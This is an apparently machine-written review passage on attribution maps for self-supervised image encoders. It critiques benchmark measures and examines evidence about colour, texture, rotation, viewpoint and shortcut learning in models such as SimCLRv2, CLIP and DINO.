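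The problem provably exists even in a linear model. Suppose two pixels have weights 2 and 1 and values 0.1 and 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 1 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Each ranking is correct for the change being tested. In general, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are the best methods when pixels are set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad do better when noise is added.

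This matters for the two-view benchmark. Input times gradient and Averaged Transforms multiply by the pixel's value, so a deletion test that sets pixels to zero is biased towards these methods. The encoder's pixel scaling also affects the comparison, because it determines which colour zero represents. Rankings would be more convincing if they held for several fills.

Insertion rankings were more stable across fills. Picard and colleagues explain this by noting that about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still far from anything the model normally receives. A method could therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal, regardless of which pixels the model uses on a complete photograph. Most of the deletion score came from more natural images.

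Picard and colleagues found that no existing fill removed information well while keeping the image natural. They propose optimising a fill for each model so that all the features in its second-to-last layer are zero. This works for a classifier but causes a problem for an encoder whose embedding comes from that layer, because the cosine between a zero vector and another embedding is undefined. A fill for similarity scores would need another target, such as an embedding equally similar to a wide range of photographs.

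Insertion and deletion also rank methods differently in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which explains models that label every pixel of an image. A method that alters whole regions did best on deletion but was the least stable, while a gradient method was the most stable and the fastest. Insertion tended to favour broader maps, so the paper does not rank methods by insertion alone. In the two-view benchmark, occlusion scores higher than input times gradient on conditional insertion (0.606 against 0.556) but does worse on deletion.

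Newer methods make independent tests more important. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) optimises maps directly for the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a high value on that measure shows that the optimisation worked but is not separate evidence that the map is right. The paper acknowledges that insertion and deletion curves can be sensitive to their settings. It also measures robustness to noise, the response to randomised weights and, for the best methods, the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. An encoder has no predicted class, but a comparable test would measure the smallest deletion that changes the top result of an image search, which a user of the encoder can observe.

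## What the methods have shown about learned representations

No benchmark score can prove that an attribution map is correct, so claims about an encoder that are based on these maps need to be checked without them. Often this just means altering the image, running the encoder again and measuring how much the embedding changes. Several of the claims below come from the 2023 revision by Sammani and colleagues, who looked for patterns in what SimCLRv2 responds to, but most of the checks come from other groups.

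### Colour

To study colour, Sammani and colleagues used feature inversion, which rebuilds a picture from an encoder's features. The program starts from random noise $J$ and adjusts its pixels until the features $\phi(J)$ at some layer match those of a photograph $I$:

$$\min_J\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(\phi(J),\phi(I)\big)+10^{-8}\,\mathrm{TV}(J)+10^{-7}\,R(J).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, TV favours smooth areas, and $R$ penalises extreme pixel values. They did this for the third, fourth and fifth layers of a ResNet-50 from SimCLRv2 and for the same network trained as a classifier. The colours in the SimCLRv2 pictures faded with depth, and they conclude from this that the encoder gradually discards colour.

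A lack of colour information in the deeper features would explain the fading. The noise starts out close to grey, and the program adds colour only if matching the features requires it. But unfinished optimisation would also leave the picture grey, and the program stops after 200 steps. Starting from a strongly coloured picture would separate the two explanations. If the wrong colours stayed after the features matched, the features would not contain the right colours.

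Inversion also produces only one of the many pictures that fit the features. Generating a large set of different pictures with the same embedding would be more informative, because the embedding doesn't encode whatever varies across them. A generator trained on photographs can make these pictures look realistic, but it also fills in missing information with typical details, so if every generated banana is yellow, the colour may come from the generator rather than the embedding.

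Sammani and colleagues say their result agrees with earlier evidence that self-supervised encoders retain less colour information than supervised ones. A stronger test is to change only the augmentations used in training. In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained three ResNet-50 encoders with MoCo v2, a contrastive method: one with the usual augmentations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour changes and blur. They then altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the cosine similarity between the original and altered versions' embeddings. To remove the baseline similarity that an encoder gives any two photographs, they first subtracted the average embedding and rescaled the space so that embeddings varied equally in all directions.

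| Change to the photograph | Untrained | Supervised | Usual augmentations | Crops and flips only | Colour and blur only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The strength of the change differs between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The colour rows confirm that colour augmentations make an encoder less responsive to colour. Training on crops and flips alone leaves the encoder more responsive to hue than an untrained network, which fits the colour shortcut described earlier.

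An encoder can preserve colour information even when a change of hue barely affects the cosine between its embeddings. Ericsson and Gouk also trained regressions to predict the colours in a set of test scenes from the embeddings. With the colour-and-blur encoder, the regression explained 22% of the variance in the colour of the spotlight, 56% for the object and 88% for the background. With the crops-and-flips encoder, the figures were 91%, 93% and 100%. A regression can recover colour in this way because it can amplify small differences that hardly affect the cosine. The inversion pictures therefore suggest that colour has little influence on SimCLRv2's similarity score, rather than that SimCLRv2 discards colour.

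### Texture

In the revision, Sammani and colleagues also suggest that SimCLRv2 is biased towards texture. In two examples, the encoder gives a tiger and a tiger cat similarities of 0.70 and 0.71, and Interaction-CAM highlights the stripes. They also collected 50 pairs of images of different objects with a shared texture, and report that the maps attributed the similarity to texture in 64% of the pairs.

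With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 76%. The choice of pairs matters more than this uncertainty. If two objects differ in everything except their texture, a map explaining their similarity can highlight little else. The 64% figure comes from pairs selected for a shared texture, so it doesn't estimate how often SimCLRv2 relies on texture when two photographs also share a shape.

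The maps are also too coarse to identify texture as the cause. A single grid cell can contain a tiger's stripes, orange fur and part of a leg. Tigers and tiger cats have similar faces and bodies too. Editing the tiger cat's picture could separate these possibilities. Painting over the stripes would remove the texture and keep the body, while cutting the picture into small tiles and shuffling them would mostly keep the texture and break up the body. The edit that reduced similarity more would show which feature mattered more. Repeating the edits on a supervised ResNet-50 would show whether contrastive training affects the result.

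Burgert and colleagues took a similar approach with a wide range of vision models, including ResNet, vision transformers and CLIP. According to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, they suppressed texture, shape or colour in the images and measured how much accuracy remained. The models were not inherently biased towards texture and relied more on local shape. This weakens the general claim of texture bias but does not directly contradict the tiger example. Stripes consist of short edges, so an encoder that matches small shapes could produce the same map as one that matches textures.

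Texture can still matter in a newer encoder such as DINOv3. Roberts and colleagues' example is a shirt and a blouse, but that pair, too, had obvious stripes in both pictures.

### Blur and darkening

Sammani and colleagues next looked for augmentations that harm the encoder. SimCLRv2 often gives a low similarity to a photograph and a blurred, darkened copy of it. They applied this combination to 50 pairs and judged that 94% of the maps highlighted meaningless regions (95% interval about 84% to 98%), so the pattern is clear for these pairs. They conclude that the combination harms performance and that designers should reconsider the brightness part of colour jitter.

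The maps do not support that conclusion. The published examples have similarities below 0.5, which is enough to show, without a map, that the encoder has largely failed to match the two pictures. A map of what the pictures have in common should then be weak and scattered, but rescaling it for display can still produce bright patches on an irrelevant part of the scene.

An alteration can also make an encoder fail on a picture without harming what the encoder learns in training. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that stronger colour distortion in SimCLR's training improved the accuracy of a classifier on its embeddings. Elsewhere in the revision, Sammani and colleagues say that blur creates harder examples that help the encoder learn invariance. Finding out whether darkening helps or harms requires training one encoder with it and one without, then comparing them on the intended task.

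Measurements by Ericsson and Gouk suggest that blur contributes more to SimCLRv2's failure than darkness. Their encoder with the usual augmentations kept a similarity of 0.77 under brightness changes from a quarter to five times the original, but only 0.29 under blur with a standard deviation of up to 20 pixels, ten times the maximum in training. On photographs with real camera blur, the similarity was 0.90, so an encoder can handle ordinary blur and still fail on extreme blur. Applying blur and darkening separately to the 50 pairs would show which one makes SimCLRv2 fail.

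### Rotation and the scores for each augmentation

Sammani and colleagues conclude that contrastive encoders are invariant to rotation even though their training does not include it. They base this on the benchmark scores of Averaged Transforms with one augmentation at a time. The table gives some of these scores for SimCLRv2 1x, all with simultaneous scoring and without guided backpropagation.

| Augmentation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
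|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.055 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.028 |
| Colour jitter | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.052 |
| Rotation by 180 degrees | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.011 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.785 | 0.898 | 0.005 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.007 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.002 |
| Blur | 0.495 | 0.849 | 0.001 |

Rotation by 60 degrees has the best deletion score, and from this the group infers that it has the greatest impact on the encoder's invariance. But the scores take no account of how similar the two pictures were to begin with. Simultaneous deletion starts at that similarity, $s_0$, and ends at 1, when both pictures are blank. Suppose a useless map makes the similarity move in a straight line between these two points. The area under the line is

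$$\frac{s_0+1}{2},$$

which is 0.95 for a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.75 for a pair that starts at 0.5. The second pair gets a much better deletion score only because the encoder matched it badly.

Average drop has the same flaw. If darkening both pictures raises a pair's similarity from 0.5 to 0.95, the formula gives a drop of zero, which is a perfect score. A pair whose similarity falls from 0.98 to the same 0.95 gets a worse score.

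The insertion curve ends at the similarity of the two intact pictures, so the insertion score gives a clue to their starting similarity. Augmentations with low insertion scores mostly have low deletion scores too, and the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.90 across the nine augmentations in the published table. If the differences came from the quality of the maps, insertion should rise as deletion falls. The scores are easier to explain if 60-degree rotation and blur produce pairs with low starting similarity, which would mean the encoder is less invariant to those two augmentations.

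The insertion scores at different angles support this reading. Of the four rotations, those of 30 and 60 degrees have the lowest scores. They leave about 15% of a square frame empty, while rotations of 90 and 180 degrees leave no empty space. If the program fills the empty corners with black, the 30- and 60-degree rotations add black areas to the picture as well as turning it.

Ericsson and Gouk measured the response to rotation directly, averaging over all angles. Their encoder with the usual augmentations scored 0.45, barely above the supervised network's 0.43. Lin and colleagues' example is also evidence against strong invariance, since a classifier on SimCLR labelled a spaniel a llama after the image was rotated 90 degrees. However, some invariance can arise without rotated training images. The encoder trained only on crops and flips scored 0.70, so learning to tolerate one spatial change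 can help with another.

Publishing $s_0$ next to each score would have prevented the misreading. An analyst could also subtract a random map's score on the same pairs, leaving the part of each score that depends on where the map's weight is.

### Occlusion and viewpoint

A photograph of half a mug and one of the mug from behind both differ from the standard picture of a mug, but cropping only imitates the first. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* therefore tests the two kinds of change separately. It works with single units of the embedding. Each unit "fires" when its value passes a threshold, which the experimenters set so that the unit fires on a fixed share $G(i)$ of all images. If $L_y(i)$ is the share of the altered pictures of object $y$ on which unit $i$ fires, its invariance is

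$$I_y(i)=\frac{L_y(i)}{G(i)}.$$

With ten objects, $G(i)$ would be 0.1. A unit that fires on 90% of the views of a mug would have an invariance of 9 out of a possible 10, or 90%. Without dividing by $G(i)$, a unit that fired on every image would look perfectly invariant. The table shows the average for the ten best units.

| What changes | Supervised (%) | MoCo v2 (%) | PIRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
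| How much of the object is hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Which object of the class | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive encoders do better than the supervised one only when something hides part of the object. Cropping can explain this, since it trains the encoder to match partial views. The last row also makes sense, because a contrastive loss pushes apart the representations of two photographs of different dogs, while supervised training uses the same label for both.

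The viewpoint result conflicts with measurements by Ericsson and Gouk. They used the same collection of photographs of 1,000 objects (ALOI) and also tested a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2. Its average similarity across viewpoints was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the supervised network.

The disagreement could come from the difference between the measures. Suppose ten of a supervised encoder's 2,048 units respond the same way to the mug from every side and the rest change with the angle. The encoder then scores well on a measure that uses only its ten best units and badly on one that uses the cosine of the whole embedding. A linear classifier can give those ten units large weights, so it benefits from the supervised encoder. An image search that ranks by cosine uses all the units and would benefit more from MoCo v2.

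In dim scenes where a spotlight changed position, the crops-and-flips encoder of Ericsson and Gouk surprisingly had a higher similarity (0.90) than the colour-and-blur encoder (0.79). This is probably because a moving spotlight reveals different parts of an object, which is more like cropping than a change in brightness. An augmentation's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate which real changes an encoder will tolerate.

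### Do better encoders have better maps?

Sammani and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of their maps with each encoder's accuracy on ImageNet. For the occlusion methods, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the insertion scores and 0.65 with average drop. If this held generally, map scores could help someone choose an encoder without labels.

They had five encoders. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation from five points is

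$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(0.75)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{5-3}}\Big),$$

which runs from −0.39 to 0.98. The data are compatible with an almost perfect relation and with a moderate one in the opposite direction. For the gradient and Grad-CAM methods, the group left out SimSiam as an outlier, so those correlations rest on four encoders, and four points need a correlation above 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. SimSiam also has the highest insertion scores of the five for guided Averaged Transforms, so leaving it out may have changed the result considerably. The revision itself acknowledges that five models may be too few.

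Scores cannot be compared across encoders while the similarity between unrelated photographs varies from one encoder to another, so adding more encoders would not help by itself. The five encoders also differ in width and architecture, and either difference could affect accuracy and map scores separately.

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020) offers a better set of models for such a study, because it compares 13 self-supervised encoders that all use the same ResNet-50 design. A correlation of 0.75 across 13 encoders would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.92. ImageNet accuracy should not be the only measure, because the comparison found that it predicts performance well on similar recognition tasks but less well on others. For example, SimCLRv2 was not among the top methods for classification with plenty of labels, but it was the best at estimating which way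 surfaces face.

Ericsson and Gouk's three encoders show that an invariance can help with one task and hurt performance on another. In the table, the flower column gives accuracy, and the face column gives the share of variance explained when a linear model predicts the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes.

| Encoder | Flower species | Facial landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual augmentations | 0.83 | 0.47 |
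| Crops and flips only | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour and blur only | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| All three embeddings joined | 0.81 | 0.65 |

An encoder that ignores position cannot locate an eye, and one that ignores colour has trouble classifying flowers. A single score for an attribution map cannot predict performance on both tasks. Joining the embeddings of three encoders avoids most of the trade-off but requires running all three.

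### Shortcuts that pass to later tasks

An encoder's shortcut can affect every system built on its embeddings. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, which links pairs of regions that contribute to a similarity score. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the figures below are from the 2024 preprint.

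Their first case is a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It uses a linear classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. The X-rays came from a pre-pandemic US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection with no COVID-19 cases and a GitHub collection with both positive and negative cases.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy (%) | Healthy or other patients flagged as COVID-19 (%) |
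|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6 | 14 |
| NIH only | 100 | 0 |
| GitHub only | 75.2 | 40 |

The classifier gets every NIH image right but wrongly labels 40% of the negative GitHub images as positive, a problem that isn't visible in the overall accuracy. BiLRP suggested a reason for these errors. When PubMedCLIP gave two positive X-rays a high similarity, the similarity came mostly from written annotations on the images, with little from the lungs. A separate map showed that the classifier also used marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. Negative GitHub images lack the marks typical of the NIH collection, so the classifier tends to label them positive.

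The test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, so the 40% represents ten patients, and its 95% interval is roughly 23% to 59%. Even so, the gap between the two sources is too large to dismiss. Comparing accuracy by source would also have exposed it, but only if someone had recorded the sources and thought to check. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that BiLRP needed neither the sources nor the classifier's labels.

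They then examined three general encoders, each with a linear classifier for eight kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish. In one pair of garbage truck pictures, CLIP matched the logos in the corners, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. In pictures of people holding fish, all three matched the people. To measure the consequences, they added a logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes.

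| Encoder | Trucks (%) | Trucks with logo (%) | Fish (%) | Fish with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo result is convincing because CLIP loses 4.5 points and the others lose at most 0.6, as expected from the maps. The fish result is more mixed. The supervised network also loses 2.0 points, so the pictures with people are probably a little harder for any encoder. Beyond those 2.0 points, Barlow Twins loses another 5.5, SimCLR 1.6 and CLIP only 0.7. The maps showed that all three encoders rely on people, but this greatly harms the classifier only with Barlow Twins.

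Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the people shortcut to cropping. A person holding a fish usually fills the centre of the picture, so most crops contain part of the person, and the encoder can match the views by matching people. Sammani and colleagues also attribute the highlighted backgrounds in their Pixel Invariance maps to cropping. Neither group trained an encoder with different crops to test the explanation.

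#### Repairing the encoder

To fix the logo problem, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that respond most to text. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0% on the trucks with logos and from 85.0% to 85.2% on the original pictures. The repair doesn't require retraining the encoder, and every classifier built on the encoder benefits. The preprint reports no such repair for the fish.

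They applied a similar idea to systems that inspect factory products for defects. One of these, D2Neighbors, compares the pixels of a new picture with those of faultless products. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Maps split by level of detail showed that the system had been relying on fine pixel noise, which the better method smooths away. Adding a slight blur at the input raised the score to 0.93. For PatchCore, which uses features from a pretrained network, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 with the better shrinking method and reached 0.96 with the blur.

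*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) found that in general encoders too, the similarity between images depends partly on JPEG compression and camera model. If one hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable trace and that hospital treats most of the severe cases, a classifier could use the scanner to predict the disease. An attribution map may not reveal this, because compression affects the whole picture, so there is no single region to highlight. Recompressing the images and measuring the change in similarity would be a better test.

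### CLIP and DINO trained on the same pictures

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come less from the data than from how an encoder learns. Their comparison cannot fully establish this, because CLIP learned from captioned internet pictures, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet. CLIP may read logos because reading them helps it match pictures to captions, or because its training pictures contain more text.

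Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images, with the same vision transformer and for the same number of passes over the data. Only CLIP's training used the captions. Linear classifiers on the two models' features reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

They then searched for pairs of pictures to which one encoder gave a similarity above 0.8 and the other a similarity below 0.5. The pairs that only CLIP matched tended to share a type of object or some written text, while those that only DINO matched tended to share colours or a visual style. Because both encoders received the same pictures, this supports the view that captions make CLIP attend to text.

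The fixed thresholds are a weakness. If CLIP gives unrelated pictures a higher similarity than DINO does, 0.8 is easier to reach for CLIP. Choosing the top and bottom few per cent of pairs for each encoder would be fairer. The selected pairs also show only how the encoders differ when they disagree, and they could disagree on just a small share of all pairs.

DINO is sensitive to colour, even though two-view training has been found to make encoders tolerate colour changes. In Ericsson and Gouk's comparison of existing encoders, a ResNet-50 version of DINO was more tolerant of changes in colour and blur than one of their two specialised encoders and less tolerant than the other. The findings on sensitivity and tolerance involve different comparisons. Recolouring one photograph leaves its objects, outlines and layout intact, and these can keep the similarity high. Two photographs of different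 objects may have little in common except their colours, so even a weak response to colour can decide the score.

The differences carry over to later tasks. With classifiers on the frozen encoders, CLIP was far better at recognising car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), while DINO was slightly better at flowers (80.7% against 78.7%), possibly because flower species often differ in colour. Liu and colleagues also connected each encoder to a language model that answers questions about pictures. CLIP scored 47.5% on questions that require reading text, compared with 40.0% for DINO, but the two were nearly equal on most other questions.

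Removing CLIP's text features stops the truck classifier from using text as a shortcut and confusing a logo with a garbage truck. Given the reading result, however, it would probably also make CLIP worse at tasks that require text, such as reading a sign or a chart. A company that offers one encoder for many purposes may therefore do better to leave the features in place and let each user remove them.

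These experiments retested some of the older findings on newer kinds of encoder. Burgert and colleagues studied texture in vision transformers and CLIP, and Liu and colleagues studied colour and text in a DINO transformer. The figures above for rotation, blur and viewpoint, along with the 64% and 94% results, all come from ResNet-50 encoders. Anyone who plans to rely on them for DINOv3 can repeat the direct checks in minutes, since altering a few hundred photographs and comparing embeddings requires no gradients or labels. The effect of scale is harder to test, and the DINO encoder in the controlled comparison was trained on less than a hundredth as many pictures as DINOv3.
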